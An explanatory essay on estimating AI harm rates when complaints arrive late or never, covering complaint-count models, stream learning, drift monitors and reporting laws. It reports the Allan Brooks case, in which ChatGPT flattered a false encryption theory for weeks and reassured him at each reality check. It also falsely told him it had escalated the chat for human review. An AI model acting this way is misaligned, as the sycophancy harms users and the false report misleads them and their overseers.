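# Estimating AI harm rates from complaints and audits that arrive weeks late

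## Why harm labels arrive late, and why most never arrive

The harm rate of an AI system is the share of its outputs, conversations or users that lead to a harm defined in advance, such as a financial loss or a mental health crisis. Estimating it requires labels, which record whether a given output led to that harm. Tests before release supply some labels, but Stanford HAI's policy brief *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025) points out that the most serious risks of advanced systems often emerge only after deployment. After deployment, labels come mainly from users' complaints and from audits, in which an investigator chooses outputs by a known rule and checks them. Both usually arrive well after the output, and many harms never lead to a complaint. A rate based on complaints therefore covers only the harm reported so far and is usually lower than the actual harm rate. Insurers and epidemiologists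 have a similar problem, since claims and case reports also arrive late.

### A harm that surfaced after weeks

Private companies hold most of the information on how AI systems perform after release, according to Stanford HAI, so outsiders can follow few cases from beginning to end. Allan Brooks's case is an exception because he gave his full transcript to reporters and Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

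Brooks, a recruiter in Ontario, had used ChatGPT for about two years when he asked it about the number pi on 6 May 2025. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) describes what followed. ChatGPT praised his loose idea that numbers change over time as a major discovery, and within days it presented the idea as a way to break modern encryption. On 15 May Brooks began sending warnings to the US National Security Agency, the Canadian federal police and other bodies. DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, a reprint of a 2025 New York Times investigation, counts 300 hours of conversation over 21 days. Brooks asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and ChatGPT reassured him each time.

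Brooks stopped believing the theory on 24 May. He had already asked Gemini, Google's chatbot, about it, and his leading questions had drawn praise. This time he described it neutrally, as a hypothetical, and Gemini's estimate of the chance that it was real was close to zero.

Brooks then asked ChatGPT to report what had happened. Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, quotes the replies. ChatGPT said it was going to "escalate this conversation internally right now", and a few hours later it claimed the conversation was "marked for human review". OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT cannot trigger a human review. Brooks also wrote to OpenAI's support team, which first sent him instructions for changing the name ChatGPT calls him by, then a general message about chatbot errors. A support agent acknowledged "a critical failure in the safeguards" only after several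 emails.

The false escalation could have kept the complaint out of OpenAI's count, because a more trusting user would have believed the report had been filed and stopped there.

### Five dates in one case

A record of the Brooks case should distinguish at least five dates: when the system produced the output, when the harm happened, when the user noticed it, when the user reported it, and when someone confirmed it.

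When harm builds up over a long conversation, choosing one message as "the output" and using its date is a convention, even though chat logs carry time stamps. Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025), the court filing in which Brooks sues OpenAI, reproduces a message sent at 2:56 a.m. on 13 May assuring him that he was not imagining things. But DT Next counts more than 5,000 exchanges, and the damage came from their accumulation.

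The harm has no single date either. Milton describes Brooks as obsessed within 48 hours. The messages of 15 May put his professional reputation at risk, and his sleep, meals and work suffered over the whole period.

Brooks noticed the problem on 24 May, eighteen days after the first chat. According to the Tech Justice Law Project filing, he had told ChatGPT by 19 May that his brother suspected mania, and the reply explained the suspicion away. So the person best placed to complain was among the last to see the problem, which is probably common with harms that change what someone believes.

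He made his reports on several dates. His request inside the chat reached nobody. He emailed support after the belief collapsed, and he filed the lawsuit in November 2025. Measured from the first chat, the delay would be a few weeks for an analyst who counts support emails and about six months for one who counts lawsuits.

The confirmation date is the hardest to fix because it depends on which harm is being confirmed. Adler ran OpenAI's safety classifiers over one conversation of more than 200 messages and, as Milton reports, they flagged unwavering agreement in 86% of ChatGPT's messages. That is good evidence about the outputs but weaker evidence about the harm. Two clinicians quoted by DT Next disagree about the harm. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the chat, saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features. The therapist Brooks began seeing in July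 did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional. The label is therefore in dispute if the harm being counted is a psychotic episode, but there is little to dispute if it is weeks of work and sleep lost while pursuing a false belief.

Courts take longer still. Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), filed on 3 February 2026, lists Brooks's suit among several coordinated actions against OpenAI. The filing came almost nine months after the first chat, and the listing is a procedural step that does not determine cause.

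Even the reported length of the episode varies. Adler gives nearly a month, DT Next gives 21 days, and Milton's timeline runs from 6 to 24 May, or 19 days. Brooks was fairly quick compared with Michael Lines, who sued OpenAI in July 2026 over a religious delusion that nearly killed him. Lines needed six months before he was ready to review his chat logs, according to Ars Technica's *Man told ChatGPT he was feeling delusional. ChatGPT insisted he was Jesus* (2026).

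### Delayed and partially labelled streams

Machine learning has a vocabulary for labels that behave like this. A data stream is an open-ended sequence of cases that arrive over time. Gomes, Grzenda and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams*, treat a stream as a mixture of two sorts of record: a case whose label is still a question mark, and a label that turns up for some earlier case. If case x arrives at time T(x) and its label y at time T(y), the verification latency, or delay, is

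V(x, y) = T(y) − T(x).

A label that never arrives has infinite latency. There are four settings, depending on whether labels are delayed and whether every case eventually gets one. The examples in the table are invented.

| Setting | Verification latency | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate, fully labelled | One time step for every case | AI-written code that a test suite runs at once |
| Delayed, fully labelled | Varies, up to a finite maximum | Forecasts on questions that all resolve within a year |
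| Immediate, partially labelled | One time step for some cases, infinite for the rest | Chats of which a reviewer rates one in a hundred on the spot |
| Delayed, partially labelled | Varies for some cases, infinite for the rest | Chats that may draw a complaint weeks later |

Labels from complaints arrive late, and most never arrive. Gomes and colleagues found in 2021 that most work on semi-supervised learning for streams, which trains on unlabelled cases alongside labelled ones, dealt with labels that arrive immediately but only for some cases. They found that the combination of delayed and missing labels still needed thorough study. This combination is awkward because, on any given day, a case whose label is late looks the same in the records as one whose label will never arrive.

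### What silence can mean

Complaints also produce almost only positive labels, because people who came to no harm do not write in to say so. The four settings leave this out. In an ordinary partially labelled stream, a label that arrives can take any value. Gomes and colleagues, for instance, propose simulating missing labels by deleting each label with the same fixed probability. The remaining labels are a fair sample, so the share of harmful cases among them estimates the share among all cases. Complaints are not a fair sample, and if nobody ever complained by mistake, the share of harmful cases among the labelled ones would be 100%, whatever the harm rate was.

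The only evidence that a conversation did no harm is the absence of a complaint. But a conversation without a complaint may also have done harm that the user will report next month, or never report.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) offers some direct evidence on how users come to stay silent. It examines 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week of December 2025, looking for cases in which Claude's answers had led users to adopt false beliefs or act against their own values. One language model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a second rated the risk of either effect in the rest. Where it rated the risk moderate or severe, the second model also searched the transcript for signs that the effect had already occurred, such as the user expressing regret. It found adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and regretted or misguided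 actions in 0.018%.

The study treats these figures as likely lower bounds. Its method can only find harm that shows within the same conversation, and a user who later regrets acting on bad advice may never come back to say so. Other users never notice the harm. Most of those who had taken on a false belief went on expressing it. The argument that the method misses cases is convincing, but classifier errors can also inflate the figures. At rates this low, two wrongly flagged conversations in every 10,000 would make up about two fifths of the larger figure.

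Feedback buttons do not supply the missing labels. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, *Who's in Charge?* finds more thumbs-up than average where the risk of such distortion was moderate or severe. Ratings stayed above average where users had adopted a false belief, but fell below average where users appeared to have acted against their own values. Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, notes in its summary of the study that people who press the buttons may not be typical users. Even so, a thumbs-up cannot serve as a label for "no harm", because users give it even after some kinds of harm.

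Many people who know that something has gone wrong do not tell anyone who could record it. Anderson (2021), in *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?*, uses surveys that the US Federal Trade Commission sponsored in 2005, 2011 and 2017. Victims complained to someone beyond family and friends in about 45% of instances. The share reported to any one organisation cannot have been higher and was probably much lower. Fraud is only a rough guide to AI harms, but missing money is easier to notice than a distorted belief, which suggests that people are even less likely to report the subtler AI harms.

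### A model of the complaint count

A small model keeps late reports and missing reports apart. Take a cohort, meaning all the conversations from one period, such as a week, and let each conversation draw at most one complaint. By the time the cohort has reached age *a*, the expected number of complaints is

N · [ h · r · F(a) + (1 − h) · f · G(a) ].

In a cohort of N conversations with harm rate h, N·h conversations lead to harm. Each harm has probability r of ever being reported, so N·h·r true reports will eventually arrive. F(a) is the share of those reports that have arrived by age *a*, and it rises from 0 to 1 as the cohort gets older.

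The second half of the formula covers false reports, which are complaints about conversations that did not cause the harm being counted. There are N·(1 − h) conversations without that harm, and f, the false-report rate, is the chance that one of them ever draws a complaint. G(a) is the share of the eventual false reports that have arrived by age *a*, and it has its own symbol because false reports may arrive at a different speed from true ones. Somebody annoyed by a refusal might complain the same afternoon, whereas Brooks needed weeks to see that anything was wrong.

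F describes only the reports that arrive, so it always reaches 1, and r accounts for those that never do. In stream terminology, and leaving audits aside, the label of a harmful conversation has finite latency with probability r and infinite latency with probability 1 − r. Complaints alone cannot separate h from r, because the number of true reports depends on h and r only through their product. False reports do not help separate them, because f is usually unknown too.

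In this invented example, a chatbot has 1,000,000 conversations a week. The harm rate is 0.2%, so 2,000 conversations a week lead to harm. The reporting probability is 5%, so 100 of those harms eventually produce a complaint, and the complaints arrive over six weeks. For now, we assume there are no false reports (f = 0).

| Weeks since the conversation | Share of eventual complaints received, F(a) | Complaints received | Complaints per conversation |
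|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10 | 0.001% |
| 2 | 30% | 30 | 0.003% |
| 3 | 55% | 55 | 0.0055% |
| 4 | 75% | 75 | 0.0075% |
| 5 | 90% | 90 | 0.009% |
| 6 | 100% | 100 | 0.01% |

After one week the raw complaint rate is 0.001%, which is too low by a factor of 200 as an estimate of the 0.2% harm rate. By the sixth week it has risen tenfold to the eventual complaint rate, h·r, of 0.01%. That is still too low by a factor of 20 because most harms are never reported, and waiting longer does not correct for them.

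The counts in the table are averages, and actual counts would vary around them. If users complain independently, a week with 10 expected complaints could easily have from 4 to 16, so the first week's figure is unstable as well as low.

Mistaken complaints can matter even when they are rare, because harmless conversations outnumber harmful ones by 499 to 1 in this example. If one harmless conversation in 10,000 drew a mistaken complaint, each cohort would receive about 100 more complaints, doubling the total with no change in the harm rate.

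The absence of a complaint is only weak evidence that a conversation was harmless. With the same numbers and f back at zero, 999,990 conversations have drawn no complaint after one week. Of these, 998,000 were harmless, 90 did harm that users will report within the next five weeks, and 1,900 did harm that nobody will ever report. The chance that a conversation with no complaint was harmful is therefore 0.199%, compared with 0.2% for all conversations. After six weeks without a complaint, it falls only to 0.19%.

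## Choosing the rate to estimate and the records to keep

The harm rate of 0.2% in the invented example depends on what counts as harm, whether to count outputs, conversations or users, what to divide by, and how long to wait for complaints. No accepted standard settles these choices. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 87 papers and the discussions at three workshops for NIST, the US standards agency. Practitioners said they lacked trusted guidelines for monitoring AI systems after release, and one said it was "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how". The report collects opinions and does not measure how widespread each problem is, but *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) also found no agreement on how to analyse incident data or compare it over time.

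### Defining the harm

The clinicians' disagreement over Brooks showed that "mental health crisis" is too vague a term for counting cases. Epidemiologists deal with this problem by writing a case definition, a test that every reviewer applies the same way to every report. It should exist before anyone reads the complaints, because a definition written afterwards tends to fit whatever people complained about.

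Mengesha and colleagues offer a template called SORT, for Subject, Opportunity, Risk event and Timeframe. The subject is who or what is at risk, the opportunity is what exposes them to the harm, and the risk event is the thing to count. The four parts form the question "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?" Their main example covers conversations in which US users seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The risk event is the chatbot encouraging such thoughts or acts, or failing to discourage them, and the timeframe is a calendar year.

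The risk event in that question is a bad response, whether or not anyone is physically harmed. That is a legitimate choice, but it produces a rate of bad responses, and converting it to a rate of injuries would require knowing how often a bad response leads to an injury.

A definition can also be so narrow that few reports fit it. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of suicide deaths among teenagers who were assisted by a chatbot. This definition would yield few full matches and many partial ones, such as deaths among adults or attempts by teenagers. They treat a high ratio of partial to full matches as a sign that the question should be broadened.

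### Outputs, conversations or users

Suppose the invented chatbot's 1,000,000 weekly conversations contain 20 outputs each and come from 250,000 users. If the 2,000 harmful conversations belong to 2,000 different people, 0.8% of users are harmed that week. If they belong to 500 people with four harmful conversations each, 0.2% are. Counting one harmful output per harmful conversation gives a rate of 0.01% of outputs. If a published rate leaves out its unit, readers could therefore misjudge it by a factor of 80.

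Counting harmful outputs works when a single output does the damage, such as a wrong drug dose or a command that deletes someone's files. It works badly for a case like Brooks's. A reviewer who saw any one of ChatGPT's roughly 5,000 replies to him would probably have found flattery or a mathematical error, and might reasonably have passed it. The estimated harm rate per output could then be zero, even though the system had taken up three weeks of a user's life. Marking every flattering reply as harmful would overcount, because one harmed person would add thousands of harmful outputs and many people receive flattery without being harmed.

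Counting conversations is only a partial improvement, because users decide where one ends. Over three weeks, someone who opens a new chat every morning adds about twenty conversations to the count, while someone who keeps a single thread going adds one.

For harm that builds up slowly, it makes most sense to count users, each followed for longer than the harm takes to develop. A week is too short. Brooks's episode fell across three calendar weeks, so a weekly count of harmed users could include him three times. Counting each person once, in the week the episode began, avoids this but lengthens the delay, which then includes the time before the user noticed anything.

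### Choosing the exposure

Exposure is the number of occasions on which the harm could have happened. If the harm in the invented example is financial loss, and only 50,000 of the weekly conversations concern money, then 4% of those conversations lead to harm, compared with 0.2% of all conversations. The 0.2% figure would fall if people started asking the chatbot for more recipes, even if its financial advice did not improve. Counting only the conversations about money avoids this problem but requires a reliable way to identify them.

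When longer use brings more risk, harms can be counted per message or per hour, as car crashes are counted per mile. Mengesha and colleagues show the effect of dividing by distance for US autonomous vehicles. Reported crashes with injury or property damage rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, but crashes per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 because the estimated distance driven rose from 57 to 187 million miles.

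The complaints and the exposure also have to come from the same cohort. Suppose a company divides the complaints it receives this week by this week's conversations. With steady use, the invented chatbot receives 100 complaints a week from the six most recent cohorts, so this method gives the right eventual complaint rate of 0.01%. If use then doubles to 2,000,000 conversations in a week, the company receives 20 complaints about the new conversations and 90 about older ones. Dividing 110 by 2,000,000 gives 0.0055%, so the complaint rate seems to have almost halved although the chatbot is no safer.

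### A worked case: chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues applied their self-harm question to 2024 and 2025. They sort evidence into four tiers. In Tier 1, the analyst reads the figure directly from an authoritative source, such as mandatory crash reports. In Tier 2, which includes the self-harm estimates, the analyst combines partial sources. In Tier 3, experts give a plausible range. In Tier 4, the analyst gives no estimate because the experts' range spans more than two orders of magnitude or they cannot agree.

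The calculation has three steps:

1. From ChatGPT's weekly users, its US share (about 18%) and its share of web traffic to chatbots, they estimated that US weekly users of all chatbots grew from 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025.
2. They multiplied these by 0.15%, OpenAI's figure for the share of weekly users whose chats show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and added up the months.
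3. They multiplied the result by the share of undesired responses, which they took from OpenAI's tests on difficult conversations as about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | × 6 |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Conversations in which users sought support (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
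| Harmful responses per exposed conversation | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

The AI Incident Database is a public collection built mainly from news reports. Its matching entries rose sixfold, while the estimated harm per exposed conversation fell by almost half. The twelve entries from 2025 mixed six cases of individual people with three safety tests and three general accounts of a problem. Press attention can also raise such counts.

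The method places each question in one of four categories. In "Escalating" cases, exposure and harm per exposure are both rising, and in "Receding" cases neither is rising. In "Mitigating" cases, exposure rises while harm per exposure falls, and in "Concentrating" cases exposure falls while harm per exposure rises. To allow for error, the analyst gives each estimate an uncertainty factor. A factor of two means that the true value has a 95% chance of lying between half and twice the estimate. Mengesha and colleagues chose factors they describe as rough, two for harm and 1.5 for exposure, and classified a large number of random draws. The resulting weights were 58.6% for "Mitigating", 9.8% for "Escalating" and 31.6% for "Unclassifiable".

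These weights depend heavily on the assumptions. The calculation applies ChatGPT's figures to every chatbot, although ChatGPT's share of users fell from around 80% to around 60% over the two years. It also applies a share that OpenAI published in October 2025 to every month since January 2024, so all the growth in exposure comes from growth in users. The total counts user-weeks, so five such conversations by one person in a week count once, while a single conversation that runs over three weeks counts three times. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty.

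The harm estimate is the exposure estimate multiplied by the share of undesired responses, so dividing harm by exposure returns that share, averaged over the year. The fall from 60% to 33% is therefore OpenAI's own test result, and it holds for chatbots in general only if the tests resemble real conversations and other companies improved at the same pace. The random draws treat harm and exposure as independent, so the weights do not reflect this dependence. I would not be surprised if responses improved, but the case study is weak evidence of how much.

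### When to close a cohort

Waiting longer catches more complaints but makes the estimate older. In the invented cohorts, stopping the count after four weeks would miss 25 of the 100 eventual complaints, and stopping after six would miss none. Real delays have no fixed limit. Mengesha and colleagues' software waits three months after a period ends before analyzing it. For May 2025, that wait would catch Brooks's emails to OpenAI's support team but not his lawsuit in November.

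The closing age should be the same for every cohort and stated with the published figure, as in "complaints received within twelve weeks". Comparing a twelve-week-old cohort with a four-week-old one would make the newer model look safer than it is. Complaints that arrive after closing should still be recorded, to show how many the published figure leaves out.

### What to record about each complaint

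| Record | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Identifier of the output or conversation, and of the user | Nobody can assign the complaint to a cohort or recognise a repeat complaint |
| Model version | An improvement in one version disappears in the average over all of them |
| Date of the output | Nobody can calculate the delay |
| Dates when the harm happened and the user noticed it | Slow-growing harm looks the same as slow reporting |
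| Date of the report | Nobody can work out how many complaints had arrived by a given age |
| Date of confirmation | Later analysts cannot tell which complaints were still unconfirmed at the time |
| Channel, such as email, feedback button or lawsuit | A new complaint button looks like a rise in harm |
| Links between duplicates | One case counts several times |
| Outcome of the review, including "undecided" | False reports stay in the count |

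Duplicates can far outnumber the distinct cases. In the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, another collection built from news, Mengesha and colleagues found 8 entries for 2024 that matched their self-harm question and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general accounts, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. The monitor groups articles within a four-day window, so later coverage of the same death can become a new entry. A company has the same problem when one person reports through several channels, as Brooks did.

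The recorded outcome of a review should include each reviewer's decision, because reviewers often disagree. Mengesha and colleagues had three or four people judge whether incidents matched a question, and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The average kappa was 0.68 for a question about chatbots and 0.56 for one about injuries from autonomous vehicles. These figures are rough because there were so few raters, but they suggest that a single reviewer's decision is an uncertain label.

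Even a complete complaint form is of little use if the company cannot find the output it describes. Practitioners told Rao and colleagues that logging is difficult when a system's components run in different places. A chatbot's answer, for example, may depend on a model, a search tool and a safety filter that keep separate logs.

### Logs that disappear before the complaint arrives

Deleting conversations quickly protects privacy, but keeping them longer preserves the transcripts that late complaints refer to. If the invented company deletes its logs after four weeks, 25 of each cohort's 100 complaints will arrive after the transcript is gone. A larger share of these late complaints probably involves harms that users are slow to recognise, so counting only complaints with a surviving transcript would understate those harms.

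A company can reduce the conflict by keeping different kinds of records for different lengths of time. Weekly totals of conversations by model version contain almost no personal information, so the company can keep them indefinitely as a record of exposure. A short record with a coded identifier, the date and the model version is enough to place a late complaint in its cohort. The company could delete the full transcript early unless a complaint arrives first, in which case it would keep the transcript until the review ends. Users can also supply their own copies, as Brooks did, though users who save their chats may not be typical.

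The short record still carries a privacy risk, because timestamps and details of activity can identify users even when the identifier alone reveals nothing, according to a warning cited by Rao and colleagues. The short record also cannot replace the transcript in a review, since an analyst could count a late complaint but might never learn whether it was false. I know of no retention period that both protects privacy and keeps enough to review harms that come to light many months later.

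### What the law makes companies report

Three laws set reporting deadlines. The EU AI Act covers serious incidents involving high-risk systems, a legal category that includes certain uses in areas such as employment and law enforcement. The California and New York laws apply to developers of frontier models, which both laws define as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The deadlines below come from the European Commission's *Article 73*, as it stood in July 2026, and from the state acts themselves, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

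| Law | Normal deadline | Shorter deadlines | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | 15 days after becoming aware of the incident | 10 days for a death; 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure | December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system |
| California SB 53 | 15 days after discovering the incident | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | January 2026 |
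| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours after determining, or having good reason to believe, that an incident occurred | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | January 2027 |

An amendment published on EUR-Lex postponed the EU's rules for high-risk systems. The *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* from Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, give the same new dates for the duty to report incidents. Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must separately report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the authorities do not have to combine or publish the two sets of reports.

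The state laws set a very high threshold for reporting. California's "critical safety incident" includes harm from a catastrophic risk, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The other categories are deaths or injuries from tampering with or theft of a model's weights, deaths or injuries from loss of control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. New York uses the same definition. The invented chatbot could harm 2,000 people separately every week without triggering a report under either law, and Brooks's case would not qualify.

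The European definition is wider, since a single death or serious harm to one person's health can be enough. But Article 73 covers harm from a general chatbot only if the chatbot counts as a high-risk system.

All three deadlines start when the company learns of the incident, so they limit only the last part of the delay. Even if a 15-day deadline had applied to Brooks's case, it would not have started until his first email to OpenAI.

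The reports would also be poor data for estimating a harm rate. The California and New York forms record the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. They do not record when the system produced the output, when anyone noticed the harm, or how many people used the model. Both states exempt the reports from public-records law and will publish only anonymised yearly summaries, California from 2027 and New York from 2028.

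Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, add that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, often cannot observe incidents. Matias and Zhang want reporting duties to extend to the companies that deploy the models, and argue that the RAISE Act gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting. Such laws mainly serve purposes other than estimating a rate. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the European duty as a way to give authorities early warning of harmful patterns and to make providers accountable. A few well-described incidents can serve those purposes even when nobody knows how many others went unreported.

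## What stream-learning methods do with late and missing labels

Even with complete records, most of a chatbot's conversations never receive a label. Stream learning, the branch of machine learning for continuously arriving data, has several ways of coping with this. Most of them train a classifier, a program that predicts a case's label or its probability from features such as a conversation's topic and wording. These methods are designed to keep individual predictions accurate as conditions change. But the harm rate is an average over all cases, and a classifier that helps reviewers find harmful conversations can still estimate that average very badly.

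### Why a label is missing

Calling a missing label infinitely late leaves out the reason why it is missing. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, therefore separate the delay from the question of whether a label ever comes. In their notation, the label of case k is available at time t when

O(k, t) = 1[k + Δ(k) ≤ t] · A(k)

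equals 1. Δ(k) is the delay, and the bracket is 0 until the delay has passed and 1 afterwards. A(k) is 1 if someone eventually supplies a label and 0 if nobody does. For a harmful conversation in the complaint model, r is the chance that A(k) is 1, and F(a) describes the delay.

If neither factor depends on the true label or on the classifier's prediction, an estimate from the labelled cases is merely out of date. If A(k) depends on either, waiting does not remove the bias. Statisticians distinguish three situations:

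| Labels are missing | Example | What the labelled cases can show |
|---|---|---|
| Completely at random | Reviewers read a random one in every hundred chats | The harm rate, directly |
| At random, given the features | Reviewers read every chat about money and 1% of the rest | The harm rate, after weighting each group by its size |
| Not at random | Harmed users complain and unharmed users do not | The harm rate only with extra knowledge of who complains |

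Benchmarks that delete labels at random test the easiest of these situations, whereas complaints belong in the last row.

Delays that differ between harmful and harmless cases can also distort estimates, even when every label eventually arrives. Prati and de Faria simulated a stream in which positive labels took 60 steps to arrive and negative labels took 5. In one run, recall, the share of actual positives that the classifier finds, was 0.859 on the labelled cases when the true value was 0.711. But over 200 runs of another simulated stream with similar delays, the average error was close to zero, so chance may explain much of that gap. The delays affect the estimated share of positives more directly, because recent labelled cases contain too many of whichever label arrives sooner.

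### Waiting for labels

The simplest method is to wait for each label and then train on it. *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) describes the procedure as a queue:

1. A case arrives, the classifier makes a prediction, and both go into the queue.
2. When the label arrives, the case leaves the queue.
3. The program scores the stored prediction against the label and trains the classifier on the case.

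This procedure produces an updated classifier and a running measure of its accuracy, but it assumes that every label eventually arrives. Recent work often still assumes this; *DT-GOL* (2026), for example, has each label arrive after a fixed number of steps, L. The classifier therefore learns only from cases at least L steps old, although it has to predict current ones. With a six-week delay, the invented chatbot's classifier would be about 6,000,000 conversations behind.

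In simulations, *The Impact of Latency on Online Classification Learning* (2010) found that long label delays that varied randomly from case to case could substantially reduce accuracy after a change in the data, and that accuracy recovered slowly.

With complaints as labels, only 100 of each week's 1,000,000 conversations would leave the queue, and the other 999,900 would stay in it forever. Prati and de Faria's algorithm removes a case once it is too old to affect the current estimate noticeably. That limits the memory needed, but we still would not know whether the removed conversation did harm.

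If there are no false reports, the 100 conversations that leave the queue are all harmful. A classifier trained only on them could fit its training data by labeling every conversation harmful. Developers therefore need harmless examples too, and a tempting way to get them is to count a conversation as harmless once enough time has passed without a complaint.

### Spreading known labels to similar cases

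Semi-supervised methods also use the cases without labels. Gomes and colleagues describe self-training, which works as follows:

1. Train a classifier on the labelled cases.
2. Use it to predict labels for the unlabelled cases.
3. Treat its most confident predictions as if they were true labels.
4. Retrain on the enlarged set, and repeat as new cases arrive.

Their survey also covers cluster-then-label methods, which first group similar cases without using labels. Every case in a group then gets the most common label among the group's labelled cases.

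Self-training and clustering both label cases that nobody checked, so a harm rate calculated from those labels depends on each method's assumptions. Self-training assumes that confident predictions are mostly right, and when they are wrong, the classifier trains on its own mistakes. Clustering assumes that similar cases usually share a label. Both methods also need the labelled cases to resemble the unlabelled ones.

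These assumptions fail when harms are rare. Suppose all 2,000 weekly harms are financial losses in the 50,000 conversations about money, and a clustering program puts exactly those conversations in one cluster. If conversations without complaints count as unlabelled, the only labels in the cluster are the 100 complaints. The program would then mark all 50,000 conversations as harmful, giving an overall harm rate of 5%, or 25 times the true 0.2%. If conversations without complaints count as harmless, they outnumber the complaints, so the program would mark the whole cluster as harmless and estimate a rate of zero.

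Better labels alone would not fix this. Suppose reviewers correctly labelled a random 5,000 of the money conversations and found 200 harmful ones. Most of the labels would still be "harmless", so a majority vote would again give zero. If the features revealed only the topic, self-training would also give zero, because each money conversation would have a 4% probability of being harmful and the only confident prediction would be "harmless".

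The solution is to keep the probabilities and add them up. Fifty thousand conversations at 4% each give the correct total of 2,000 expected harms. This works here because the reviewers chose conversations at random within the group.

### Detectors that watch the error rate

Concept drift is a change in the relation between a case's features and its label. Many drift detectors look for it by tracking how often a classifier is wrong. A widely used one, the Drift Detection Method or DDM, calculates the share of errors p among the n labelled cases so far, and its standard deviation

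s = √(p(1 − p)/n).

DDM stores the values of p and s from when p + s was lowest. It raises an alarm when the current p + s reaches the stored p plus three times the stored s. It reports the alarm and where in the stream it went off, but doesn't estimate the harm rate. The method assumes that errors among labelled cases are representative of errors among all cases.

A detector that relies on labels cannot react to a change until labels from after the change arrive, so late labels delay its alarm. If every label comes 10,000 cases late, the detector receives the same sequence of errors and raises its alarm 10,000 cases later. For the invented chatbot, 10,000 conversations take less than two hours, while six weeks of complaints cover 6,000,000 conversations.

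A fixed delay is also simpler because the labels keep their original order. When delays vary, labels from before and after a change arrive together. Suppose the chatbot's harm rate doubles at the start of a week and the reporting probability stays the same. The company would receive 110 complaints that week instead of 100, because 90 of them concern older conversations. The weekly count would then rise to 130, 155, 175 and 190 before reaching 200 in the sixth week. A more visible complaint button that doubled the reporting probability for new conversations would produce the same counts.

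Even with every label available, a change in the error rate is hard to interpret. Take a classifier that recognises 90% of positive cases and 70% of negative ones. If a share h of cases is positive, its error rate is

0.1·h + 0.3·(1 − h).

When h rises from 5% to 50%, the error rate falls from 29% to 20%, although the classifier is exactly as good as before. With a classifier like this, Prati and de Faria found that changes in h alone could raise the chance of a DDM alarm during a run by up to 70 percentage points. They count these as false alarms because the classifier has not deteriorated. Someone monitoring harm wants to detect changes in h, but can't tell from the alarm whether h changed or the classifier got worse. DDM also looks only for increases in the error rate, and a rise in harm would lower this classifier's error rate.

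Repairing a model after a drift alarm also takes time. In *On the Impact of Industrial Delays when Mitigating Distribution Drifts*, Simonetto, Cordy and colleagues studied about 1.1 million transactions from the bank BGL BNP Paribas. Labels typically took 10 days to arrive, and deploying a retrained model took another 28. Tests that ignored both delays overstated by up to 39.86% how well drift detectors limited the loss of performance. The study covers one bank's system and treats both delays as constant, but any company that has to check a new model before releasing it would face the same problem.

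### Monitors that need no labels

Because labels arrive late, companies often monitor things they can measure immediately. They can check whether the features of incoming cases have changed, whether the classifier has become less certain, or whether its scores have shifted. They can also run two classifiers and count how often they disagree. These monitors measure change, which companies use as a substitute for measuring performance.

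A common measure is the Population Stability Index, or PSI. The analyst divides cases into categories and compares each category's old share p with its new share q:

PSI = Σ (q − p) · ln(q/p).

*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) reports that financial firms often treat a PSI above 0.2 as a significant shift, a rule of thumb with no known error rate. Suppose conversations about money grow from 5% to 10% of the chatbot's total. If 4% of them still lead to a loss, the overall harm rate doubles from 0.2% to 0.4%. But the PSI, calculated by splitting conversations into those about money and all others, is only about 0.04, far below 0.2.

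A more sensitive threshold would catch that change, because the mix of conversations did shift. Other changes leave nothing to catch. Zliobaite (2010), in *Change with Delayed Labeling*, examined when a change is detectable before the labels come. The argument starts by splitting the joint distribution of features x and harm into two parts:

P(x, harm) = P(x) · P(harm | x).

Unlabelled data contain information only about P(x), the distribution of the features. If P(harm | x) changes while P(x) stays the same, unlabelled samples from before and after the change follow the same distribution. An alarm rule that uses only those samples is therefore just as likely to raise a false alarm before the change as to raise an alarm after it, however much data it has.

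For example, a government might move a tax deadline. Users keep asking the same questions and the chatbot keeps giving the same answers, but those answers now cost people money. Monitoring only the text would not detect this harm.

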